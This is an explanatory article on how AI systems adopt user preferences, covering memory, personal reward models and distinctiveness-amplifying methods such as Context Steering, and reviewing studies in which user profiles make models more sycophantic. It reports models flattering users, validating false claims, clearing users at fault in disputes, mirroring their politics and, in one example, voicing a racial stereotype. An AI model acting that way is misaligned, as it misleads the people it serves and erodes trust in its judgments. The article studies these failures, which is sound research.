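# Which Distinctive User Preferences an AI Assistant Should Decline to Adopt

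## What it means for an assistant to adopt a user's preference

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which write text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Without information about the user, a model answers the same question in much the same way for everyone. Personalization means changing an assistant's answers based on known or inferred information about the user. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard feature of services with hundreds of millions of users. Most personalization is convenient and harmless. But users differ in their errors and bad habits as well as their tastes, and an assistant that adopts all of these will sometimes work against the user's interests.

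A user named Mara has a user profile, a short summary of her traits, views and wishes that the assistant reads before it answers. According to her profile, she likes short answers, is vegetarian, believes that antibiotics cure the flu, and wants praise for every draft she shows. The assistant can adopt an item in the profile, which means letting it determine the content or aim of the answer. It can accommodate the item, adjusting tone, examples or framing without letting the item determine what it treats as true or advisable. Or it can decline the item and give it no influence.

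| Line in Mara's profile | Adopt | Accommodate | Decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes short answers | Every answer is brief | Answers are brief until a question needs more, such as one about drug interactions | Length depends on the question alone |
| Is vegetarian | Recipes and restaurant tips leave out meat | A question about iron gets the full facts, with lentils as the first example | Dinner ideas include beef |
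| Believes antibiotics cure the flu | The assistant suggests asking a doctor for antibiotics | The assistant explains why antibiotics fail against a virus, and why she may have felt better after taking them | She gets the same flu advice as anyone else |
| Wants praise for every draft | Every draft gets praise | The review starts with what works and puts the faults gently | She gets the review a stranger would get |

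Adopting the first two lines is usually right. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, uses the vegetarian as an example. Someone who has mentioned the diet once should get vegetarian options when they later ask for meal ideas, and OpenAI tests for this. Adopting the third line would send Mara to a doctor for a drug that does nothing against a virus, and adopting the fourth would leave her with a worse draft. Declining the third line outright also has a drawback, because she would get sound advice without learning why her own remedy fails.

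Accommodating a preference is harder than it looks in the table. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated 54.6% of personalized answers no better than generic ones. Even the strongest models scored only slightly above the neutral point. Personalization required both choosing the right facts about a user and working them into the answer.

### How information about a user reaches the assistant

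The simplest way for a user to get an assistant to adopt a preference is to write it down. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* separates instructions, which contain what Claude should consider, from styles, which govern how Claude formats and delivers its answers. Mara's taste for brevity fits under styles and her diet under instructions. If she typed in her view of antibiotics, it would go under instructions too.

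A developer can also assemble a profile from a questionnaire. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people completed five daily conversations with a chatbot about their relationships. For one group, the researchers had a language model turn each person's answers to a long survey into a plain-English summary, with headings that included diet, hobbies, personality, politics and values. The summary replaced numbers with phrases, so a score of 4 out of 5 for concentration became "often stays on task".

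Memory is the store of facts and summaries from past conversations that an assistant carries into new ones. ChatGPT's first version, from April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that automatically compiles memory from past chats. The 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

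Assistants adopt many preferences without being asked to, and some of these are inferred. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. Most entries stayed close to what the user had written, but others went beyond it. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the stored entry read "User likes Nirvana," though the user may have been buying a present. A language model acting as judge rated 9% of the entries as weakly supported or unsupported, although some of those drew on uploaded files that the judge did not have.

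So even if Mara never asked for praise, a system could infer that she wants it by noting which reviews she thanked it for. The difference seems to matter to people. Kirk and colleagues' participants viewed methods that ask for preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles.

### Where the information acts

In deployed products, a user's preference mostly acts through the text the model reads. The developer inserts the profile or memory into the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, and the model stays the same for everyone. This method can work well. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated people's tastes from about 128,000 votes on Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers. They then described a user's tastes in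 the prompt of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They estimated that the user would prefer the result to the plain answer 68% of the time, compared with 65% for picking the best of ten models' answers for that user. Text also helps with setting limits, because a person can read it and delete the line about antibiotics.

The second place is the reward. Developers commonly train assistants on human choices: people see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A reward model is a further model, trained on those choices to score answers, and the assistant's training then pushes it towards answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

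P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the score, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts r until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones.

There is only one r in that formula, however many people did the choosing. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, show the trouble with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% unhappy every time. Mixing the two answers in proportion leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. The remedy is to give each user i a separate reward:

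P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, i) = σ(rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂))

Learning rᵢ from scratch would typically take thousands of choices per person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, avoid this by assuming that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base functions:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹φ¹(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(x, y)

The base functions φ come from many people's choices, and only the weights λ are specific to the individual. About ten answers from a new user are enough to estimate the weights. The system can then steer a model towards that user's reward as the model writes, without retraining it. In a test, real users preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

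Suppose, for simplicity, that the base functions measure brevity, absence of meat, agreement with the user's medical views, and praise. Mara's choices would yield four positive weights. The formula does not distinguish the last two in kind from the first two, because rᵢ only predicts which answer she would pick. Real base functions are harder to inspect. Barreto and colleagues point out that even the person who has a preference may not know the features behind it, so there may be no identifiable feature to remove.

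Fradkin and colleagues' model of choice gives accuracy a separate weight for each user, and that weight cannot be negative. Other things being equal, then, no user in the model prefers an answer for being less accurate. But if Mara were offered a correct answer about the flu and one that confirms her view, she could well choose the second, and a personal reward without the model's restriction would learn to score that answer higher.

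It is less clear how much a separate reward adds in practice. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on choices recorded from 1,500 people, then brought 530 of them back to judge the results. Fine-tuning beat putting user information in the prompt, but the version with a learned code for each person did only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's pooled choices.

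The third place is decoding, the step where a model chooses the next word from its probabilities. In *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025) run a model tuned on one user's writing alongside the general model and favour words that the tuned model rates higher than the general model does, so words are chosen partly for how they differ from the general model's preferences.

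### Five kinds of preference

OpenAI lists three forms a preference can take: an instruction about how to respond, a personal preference or constraint, and an implicit preference, such as local tips for someone who lives near San Francisco. That list is useful for building a memory system, but sorting preferences by subject is more useful for deciding which to adopt. Sorted this way, there are five kinds.

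Style preferences concern how an answer looks and sounds, such as its length or use of tables and emoji. Task preferences are requirements the answer has to meet, such as no meat in a recipe or strong air conditioning in a hotel. A belief is a claim about how things are. A habit is a pattern in what someone does, whether or not they would defend it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that follows the behaviour will give direct answers, while one aimed at helping the person learn would offer hints. A wish for approval is a wish for the assistant to judge the user or their work favourably. Mara's profile has one of each type except a habit.

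The belief differs from the other examples because it is not strictly a preference. If Mara says she dislikes mushrooms, the assistant can take her word for it, but if she says antibiotics cure the flu, a clinical trial could show that she is wrong. Acting on her dislike of mushrooms gives her what she wants, while acting on her belief about antibiotics gets in the way of her goal, which is to recover.

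Software mostly ignores the distinction between tastes and convictions. Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52% of the memories they examined. Of those, 73% recorded desires and 11% recorded beliefs, and all were kept as short sentences in the same store. The DeepMind profiles likewise put diet and politics in one summary. A personal reward represents both tastes and convictions as weights.

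Existing filters sort by sensitivity or relevance instead. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not store topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics by default. This rule would exclude a diagnosis of coeliac disease, which is true and useful for recipes, but apparently not a false belief about car engines. Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use only details that clearly bore on the question, so career advice would take into account a user's mathematics degree but not their Buddhism. This relevance rule is sensible, but it fails on Mara's third line because her belief about antibiotics is the most relevant detail in her profile when she asks what to do about her flu.

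### Distinctive, extreme, harmful and false

A preference is distinctive when it sets a user apart from most others, so whether it is distinctive depends on other people's preferences as much as the user's. Being distinctive, extreme, harmful and false are separate properties, though it is easy to confuse the first with the others.

Among people who mostly want long, detailed answers, Mara's preference for short ones is distinctive, but it isn't extreme, harmful or false. Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena users differ in their preferences for length and tables. The view that slavery is wrong in every possible case is extreme because it sits at the end of the scale, but nearly everyone holds it and it does no harm. Staying up too late with a phone is harmful, but it is also common and moderate, and it makes no claim that could be false. Many people believe that the Great Wall of China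 is visible from the Moon, which is false but harmless.

A single preference can have all four properties, as a rare conviction that insulin is poison would. But a measure of how unusual a preference is cannot distinguish that conviction from a preference for short answers, and it misses the late nights entirely.

### Declining a preference is not refusing a request

Declining a preference differs from refusing a request because the assistant still does the task, but without letting the preference shape the result. When Mara asks for comments on a draft, the assistant gives them without automatic praise. When she asks about the flu, it gives an answer that does not rely on antibiotics. An assistant can also adopt a preference while refusing a request. If Mara asked for help forging a prescription, it could follow her preference for brevity by refusing in a single sentence.

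A user will also notice a refusal but may not notice a declined preference. Some systems do tell the user. Claude shows a message the first time it leaves something out of memory because the topic is sensitive, and the user can then turn such storage on. ChatGPT may list the chats, memories or files that contributed to an answer, although OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. In the DeepMind study, the model was instructed not to mention that it had the survey, so a user in Mara's position could not have told which lines of her profile had shaped an answer and which the assistant had set aside.

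## How rewarding distinctiveness amplifies whatever sets a user apart

The developer's definition of good personalization partly determines which lines of Mara's profile shape her answers. Some methods use a distinctiveness objective, a training or decoding target that scores an answer by how much better it fits this user than users in general. This objective rewards answers for reflecting how Mara differs from other users, and those differences include her belief about antibiotics as well as her taste for short answers.

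### Why developers want difference

The motive for rewarding distinctiveness is reasonable. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who "represents no real person particularly well". The resulting assistant gives bland answers and will probably suggest *Titanic* to someone who asks for a romantic film.

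*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) measured this pull towards the popular when an AI agent chooses on someone's behalf. The researchers showed GPT-4o about 50 pairs of Facebook pages for each of 1,000 American users and asked which page in each pair the person should follow next. The person already followed both pages, so neither answer could be wrong, and a random pick from each pair served as the human baseline. A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalized one had their age and gender, ten more pages they followed and a 20-line summary of their status updates. Pages with fewer followers in the data counted as more distinctive (Eminem had 12,353, Edith Piaf 69). Both agents chose more popular pages than the baseline, the generic one by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalized one by 0.08.

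In a second study, 348 people each picked at least ten films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150, and agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for them. The generic agent's picks were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than the people's own. The personalized agent, which worked from a summary of each person's ChatGPT history, made picks that were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the person's own. Its picks were also less varied by 0.18 standard deviations on one measure, though their spread across genres stayed the same.

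An agent that copied people faithfully would not make them more distinctive than they are. Matz and colleagues also found that the people with unusual tastes were mostly not the ones who got unusual picks. Only agents that had seen a person's actual choices in the same domain, such as films, did much better. So an agent can make someone look distinctive without capturing what is distinctive about them. Some of the difference may be invented. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models and found that 35% to 49% of their personalized claims about users went beyond the evidence.

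None of the agents in the Facebook and film studies had a distinctiveness objective. They overshot when given an ordinary prompt with a profile in it. The methods below are designed to find what sets a user apart.

### Comparing one user with the others

Difference-aware Personalization Learning, or DPL, is the most literal of these methods. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, start from the idea that people's differences shape their preferences, so a profile built only from a user's own history misses what matters most. Their task is to write the review that a particular person would write of a film, album or book. DPL works as follows:

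1. The system retrieves eight of the user's past reviews.
2. For each one, it gathers other people's reviews of the same item and sorts the reviewers into five clusters by the similarity of their texts.
3. It takes the most central reviewer from each of the four clusters that do not contain the user. These four stand in for everybody else.
4. A language model compares the user's review with those four on three dimensions. Writing style covers vocabulary and sentence structure, emotional style covers tone, and semantic style covers how dense and orderly the content is.
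5. A language model merges the differences with the user's own reviews into a profile, and the generator reads that profile before it writes the new review.

On Amazon reviews, DPL scored slightly higher than every rival method on every measure. One of these, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a generated review shares with the one the person really wrote. For books, it was 0.271 without personalization, 0.327 with the best rival method and 0.332 with DPL. The improvement over no personalization was larger for the half of users whose reviews were furthest from the average, as the theory predicts. When Qiu and colleagues made the contrast more extreme, by replacing the four central reviewers with the four least similar to the user, the scores dropped slightly.

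Comparing reviews in words is clumsy, because the prompts get long and the model can overlook a difference that no one told it to look for. The successor, which Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, call DEP, does the comparison by subtraction. It turns each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and computes

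e_diff = (1/m) · Σⱼ (e_user − eⱼ)

where e_user is the embedding of the user's review and eⱼ is that of each of the m other people who reviewed the same item. This is just the user's embedding minus the average of the others.

Suppose, to simplify, that one number in the embedding measured enthusiasm and another measured distrust of doctors. Mara reviews a book about medicine and scores 0.9 on both. Three other reviewers average 0.9 on enthusiasm and 0.1 on distrust. Subtracting their averages from her scores leaves 0 for enthusiasm and 0.8 for distrust, so her profile records her distrust but not her enthusiasm.

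A small network then compresses the user's embedding and the difference to their most informative features, and the language model receives both as strings of numbers where words would normally go. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEP beat DPL running on a 32-billion-parameter one. Most of that gain seems to come from the user's own history; the difference helps, but less than the method's name suggests. On METEOR, another measure of overlap, the system scored 0.311 for books with the history embedding alone, 0.278 with the difference embedding alone and 0.316 with both. All three versions could also read the user's past reviews.

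In *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) kept the comparison in words but dropped the three fixed dimensions. A reasoning model selects the differences that matter and suggests what might explain them, and a second pass removes those that look invalid or spurious. On books, this raised BLEU, a third overlap measure, by up to 23% over DPL. Versions that found more distinct differences per user also tended to score higher, so this benchmark gives a direct incentive to widen the search.

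### Amplifying the difference as the model writes

DPL and DEP select for difference but have no dial that turns it up. Context Steering does. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run the model twice for every word, once with information about the user and once without, and exaggerate the gap between the two. Their equation 3 reads:

CoS_λ(x | C, P) = (1 + λ) · L(x | C, P) − λ · L(x | ∅, P)

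Here x is a candidate for the next word, P is the prompt, C is the context about the user, and ∅ means no context. L is the model's raw score for the word, which the softmax function converts to a probability. At λ = −1 the context has no effect. At λ = 0 the model behaves as it would with the context in the prompt, and above zero the method amplifies whatever the context changed. The method requires no retraining but takes about twice the computation.

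With the context "I am a toddler", a low λ produces a textbook statement of Newton's second law, while a high λ produces an explanation with giggling and toy cars. In one study, 15 participants rated film descriptions as more personalized when λ was higher, with a correlation of 0.67.

The effect on a belief takes a little arithmetic. Say that Mara's profile records a contested view and she asks a yes-or-no question about it. The figures are invented. Without the profile the model endorses her view 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. With the profile it endorses it 50% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. Because the raw scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, multiplying them by 1 + λ and λ turns into raising the odds to those powers:

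odds(λ) = (odds with profile)^(1+λ) / (odds without profile)^λ = 1^(1+λ) / (1/4)^λ = 4^λ

| λ | Odds of endorsing the view | Share of answers that endorse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

(He and colleagues also write the method as a formula for probabilities, where the exponent is λ instead of 1 + λ. The table follows equation 3, which matches their own description of λ = −1 and λ = 0.)

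Rewarding distinctiveness does not amplify a preference that all users share and that the model already serves without a profile. If the model answers politely 90% of the time with or without the profile, the odds of a polite answer are 9^(1+λ) / 9^λ, which is 9 for every λ. A harmless preference with the same starting figures as the contested view is amplified by the same amount. If the profile raises the share of short answers from 20% to 50%, λ = 3 raises it further to 98.5%.

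Context Steering amplifies the model's reaction to the profile, whether or not that reaction is agreement. If Mara's profile makes the model more careful, so that it endorses her view 10% of the time instead of 20%, setting λ = 3 lowers the rate to about 1%. Context Steering could therefore in principle strengthen a correction as easily as an error, depending on the model's earlier training.

Later methods keep the contrast and change what goes into it. Bu and colleagues score each word with their user-tuned model, π_user, and the general model, π_base:

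r(x) = log π_user(x) − α · log π_base(x)

They describe the results as "user-aligned and distinctive". If the tuned model replaces the model with context, this ranks words exactly as equation 3 does when α = λ / (1 + λ), so α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 and α = 0.75 to λ = 3. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) applies the same idea to system prompts by amplifying a custom persona and subtracting the model's behaviour under a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant".

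Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *SteerX* that much of what a person writes is boilerplate. They take one of the user's past texts and measure how much more likely each word becomes when the model is also given the user's other texts. They treat words with a large increase as driven by preference. The system turns those words into a fluent description of the user and uses it to steer the model, in one version with equation 3.

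Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, give the model the same past question and answer twice, once with the user's own history and once with other people's, and store the difference in the model's internal activations. When the user asks a new question, the system adds the most relevant stored differences to the activations as the model writes. On a test of choosing the right web function for a user, accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.2% for the best prompt-only version. The two histories may also differ in topic, length or factual content, so Du and colleagues do not claim that each stored difference isolates a preference.

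### Training on the difference

The contrast can also supply a reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *PrLM*, generated answers to 5,000 questions twice, with and without the user's profile, and trained a reward model to score the profiled answer higher. They then used its score in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training strengthens the ones with higher rewards:

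r = r_correct + 0.1 · r_think + 0.1 · r_personal

The r_think term checks that the model reasons before it answers, and r_personal is the new score. Removing r_personal lowered ROUGE-1 from 36.7 to 35.1 on a task of writing titles for scholarly papers.

The reward model receives only the question and the answer, not the profile, so it can learn what personalized answers tend to look like but cannot check that an answer suits this particular person. The r_correct reward measures overlap with a reference text, not truth. In these tasks the reference is what the person actually wrote, which is a sensible definition of correct for a headline or a tweet. But if the same reward were used to score answers about flu against texts that Mara had written, it would count her mistake as the right answer.

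### The amplification argument

The worry about these methods rests on three premises:

1. The objective favours whatever separates a user from other people, or from the model's default behaviour.
2. For some users, false beliefs, harmful habits or extreme views are among the things that separate them.
3. Nothing in the score tells those differences apart from harmless ones.

If all three are true, a distinctiveness objective will strengthen some users' harmful traits along with their harmless ones, even if nobody intends it.

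The objective favours difference by design, so the main question about the first premise is how strong the effect is. DPL only writes the differences into a profile, and the generator determines how much they matter, whereas Context Steering multiplies them.

Some people also differ from others in harmful ways, and the baseline determines how many harmful traits a method amplifies. DPL and DEP use other people as the baseline, so common failings such as late nights with a phone cancel out. A universal liking for praise would cancel out too, though ordinary training may already have taught the model to flatter. Context Steering uses the model without a profile as the baseline, so it can amplify even common failings. If the profile mentions the late nights and the model leans towards them, the method amplifies that lean.

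The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Several of these methods filter the differences they find, but for a different purpose. Chen and colleagues remove spurious differences, and Zhao and colleagues remove boilerplate. Mara's belief about antibiotics would pass both filters, because she really holds it and it sets her apart. A filter that is better at finding what is truly hers will keep the belief more reliably.

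Developers of personalized training have noticed the risk. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains personalized reward models, warns that a model trained only on one user's past feedback may "amplify preference extremes". *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions bias, narrowed preferences and echo chambers, and the DEP paper says that modelling differences between users may "amplify existing biases". These warnings appear in discussions of ethics and wider impact, without supporting measurements.

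### What might prevent it

One reply is that these methods can be limited to style. Writing style is one of the three dimensions on which DPL compares users, and a profile such as "short sentences, few adjectives" is unlikely to hurt anyone. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) goes further, using a subtraction meant to remove shared content and leave only "the local stylistic residual". Some evidence suggests that limiting the methods to style would reduce performance only slightly. When DPL compared users on writing style alone, its word overlap for books was 0.330, against 0.332 with all three dimensions, although the full version did better when a language model judged the results.

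But style is hard to separate from content. DPL's emotional style includes whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, which in a review is close to the verdict. He and colleagues concluded that Context Steering changes the content of answers as well as their style. When a user who likes comedies asked about *Blade Runner 2049*, a high λ produced claims about the film's "Replicant humor" and its actors' comic delivery. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that signals about the user and factual knowledge are entangled inside the open models it studied, so strengthening one can distort the other. Keeping the restriction may also mean lower benchmark scores, since Chen and colleagues got better ones by dropping DPL's fixed dimensions.

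Another defence is that these systems are meant to write as the user, which seems right to me for ghostwriting but does not carry over to advice. Most of the tests use reviews, headlines, titles and tweets, where the model does write as the user. If Mara wants a review of a medical book in her own voice, it should contain her opinions, including the wrong ones. But an assistant that answers her question about flu is speaking for itself, and tuning an objective on ghostwriting never requires distinguishing the two.

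The same choice of tests limits the evidence. A model that reproduces an unfair review scores well on the benchmark, so the score would not reveal this kind of harm. Data for personalized reward models can have a similar gap. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a filter that treats questions with a single correct answer as non-personalizable. This is sensible, but the filtered data would contain few of the questions on which a false belief could do damage.

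The strongest reply, at least arithmetically, is that the model's other training may keep its endorsements of dangerous claims rare even after amplification. If a well-trained model endorses a dangerous claim 0.1% of the time without a profile and 0.2% with one, then λ = 3 raises the figure only to about 1.6%, which is eight times the rate with the profile alone but still low. The claims most at risk are those on which the model is already inconsistent, like the one that went from 20% to 50%.

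Bu and colleagues tune only a small set of added parameters, which they expect to keep the user's model close to the general one. Other methods allow explicit constraints on the reward, such as the shared safety model that *One Adapts to Any* suggests. Developers also have a practical reason not to set λ too high, since He and colleagues found that text tends to break down at λ of 4 or more. When they used a long history of tweets as context, a λ slightly below zero gave the best results, because much of the history was irrelevant and amplifying it made the paraphrases worse.

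### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether rewarding distinctiveness amplifies extreme beliefs. That would mean taking users with known extreme or false beliefs, applying a distinctiveness objective at several strengths, and counting how often the model endorses those beliefs.

The closest test is by He and colleagues, who gave Llama-2-7B the false context "Math is not real" and tested it on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3, and the false context lowered it no more than an irrelevant one did ("I am a middle school teacher"). This is mildly reassuring about general competence, but it is little evidence of whether the model adopted the user's belief, because the questions did not ask whether mathematics is real.

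Their examples on race are less reassuring. They asked for an explanation of Newton's second law with the context "I am a black person interested in science". At low values of λ, the model explained the physics in the ordinary way. At λ = 3, it used the example of a police officer running to stop the reader and calculated the force the officer would need. The same request from "a white person interested in science" produced a short lecture on not defining people by race. Neither user had mentioned the police or prejudice. These are single examples from an old and small model, but they show the method amplifying one of the model's own associations and presenting it as a response to the user.

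Two studies each have part of the missing design. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gives models philosophy and law questions along with a user's firm statement of a wrong answer, then adds a random user profile to see whether the models give in more often. The profile is ordinary text in the prompt, and nothing amplifies it. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) steers a model during decoding to match each user's tolerance for toxic language. But it steers away from the kinds of toxicity that a user minds most, so it cannot show what would happen if a system amplified a user's liking for certain kinds of toxicity.

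## The wish to be agreed with and praised

Researchers have studied Mara's wish for praise more than the other three lines in her profile. Some of the main studies gave the assistant a profile or stored memory to read, while others tested assistants that knew only what the user had said in the current conversation. None of these studies rewarded a model for being distinctive, so their results show how far an assistant will go to please a user before such a reward amplifies the effect.

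### Sycophancy, agreement, warmth and tact

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user because they want it, when the facts or their interests call for something else. A model that has picked up the same mistake as the user from the same websites is wrong but not sycophantic. To separate the two cases, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) first asks the model each question without any user's opinion attached. It counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answered that neutral question correctly.

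*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines inappropriate agreement as validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. This is easier to apply to a single answer than a definition that includes the assistant's reason for agreeing, but it also counts honest mistakes. The study uses a language model as the grader. The grader labels the user's claim (as valid, invalid or contested, for instance), places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags answers that fail to challenge a claim in need of correction. It matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test cases.

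Agreement, warmth and tact are not faults under either definition, but they can all shade into sycophancy.

Suppose Mara describes a quarrel with her sister and asks who was in the wrong. If the assistant would side with whichever sister asked, its agreement is worthless to Mara even when she is right. Detecting this requires comparing the assistant's answers to both sides of the same conflict. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each written up from both sides. The model cleared both parties in 25% of them when given no special instructions, and in 19% when told to put accuracy before agreement.

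Warmth is difficult for a different reason. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, describe a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user while contradicting their literal words. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts support as sycophantic when it displaces independent judgment, so sympathy for Mara's bad evening would be fine. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took even neutral replies as approval. If Mara has asked whether she was wrong, she may take a kind answer that leaves the question open to mean that she wasn't.

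Suppose the plot of Mara's story doesn't work and the assistant tactfully suggests that she "might look at the pacing". Some benchmarks count any indirectness like this as sycophancy. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version was still sycophantic in 54% of its answers by that standard. The standard seems too strict, because soft wording does no harm if Mara understands what is wrong. Tact becomes sycophancy when she could reasonably read the review and send the story off unchanged.

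### Advice from models that have met the user

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use the study's chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an AI. Each student made 90 queries on average, on subjects from statistical modelling to romantic films.

The researchers then took ten disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. In all ten, the voters had blamed the writer. Five models gave short answers to rewritten versions, which ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" Each model answered without context, then with a student's conversations in the prompt, and then with a memory profile that a language model had condensed from them. An answer counted as sycophantic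 only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
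| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. With a memory profile, then, Gemini cleared the writer in roughly three quarters of cases, up from under a third.

In three of the models, the profile had a larger effect than the conversations, which is odd because the profile is only a summary of them. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause was the accompanying prompt, which told the model to personalize and may have mattered more than anything in the profile. Other results fit this suspicion. How accurately the model could describe the student's personality made no significant difference in the two models where they could check. Even conversations with no personal content, stitched together from a public dataset,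 raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

GPT 5.1 shows that the rise is not inevitable, although its starting rate of clearing blameworthy users was 41%. The study is small, and it used a simple memory system built for the purpose because commercial ones cannot be tested this way.

Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, which means presenting information through the user's own viewpoint without openly endorsing it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversations. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own politics on a four-point scale. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views. When its guess was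 very accurate, students rated the explanations a quarter to half a point closer than when the model had declined to guess.

The models therefore needed insight into the user to mirror their politics, but not to flatter them over personal disputes. Keeping politics out of a profile might reduce the mirroring, though probably not by much if the model can also see past conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini described students' politics from their ordinary queries alone, and 71% of the students rated the description as accurate, compared with 45% for Claude.

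### Matched and mismatched profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each written for a particular persona and designed to draw undeserved agreement, and gave them to 14 models, varying the text that came before each message. When the persona's one-paragraph profile came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had almost no effect.

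Conversations behaved differently. About 32,000 tokens of a persona's chat (a token is a word or part of one), with no profile, raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.55 points, and this happened even when the chat came from a different persona. An equally long run of science, mathematics and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points. So the length of the prompt was not responsible, and personal talk seems to make models more agreeable whoever is talking. (Jain and colleagues' impersonal conversations had raised agreement, so the effect of such material may depend on the model or on the text.)

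The profile's effect was almost identical for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, at 6.99 and 6.94 points, so on average the models were no more careful when the user had more to lose. The effect shrank to 3.87 points when the science questions came between the profile and the message.

An assistant could also change its manner without changing its substance. Kelley and Riedl tried to measure the two separately in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models the same question with and without a random persona that listed traits such as age, education and personality. They did not tell the models how to use the persona. A judge compared the two answers. If the persona had no effect, the personalized answer would win half the comparisons.

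On requests for personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time. But it was more accepting of the user's framing only 27% of the time, so the models questioned how users saw their problems more often when given a profile. On forum disputes where the writer was at fault, personalization softened the tone in the same way but did not change whom the models blamed. In debates, when a user disagreed with a position the model had just argued for, the personalized reply was more open to the user's view in 73% of comparisons.

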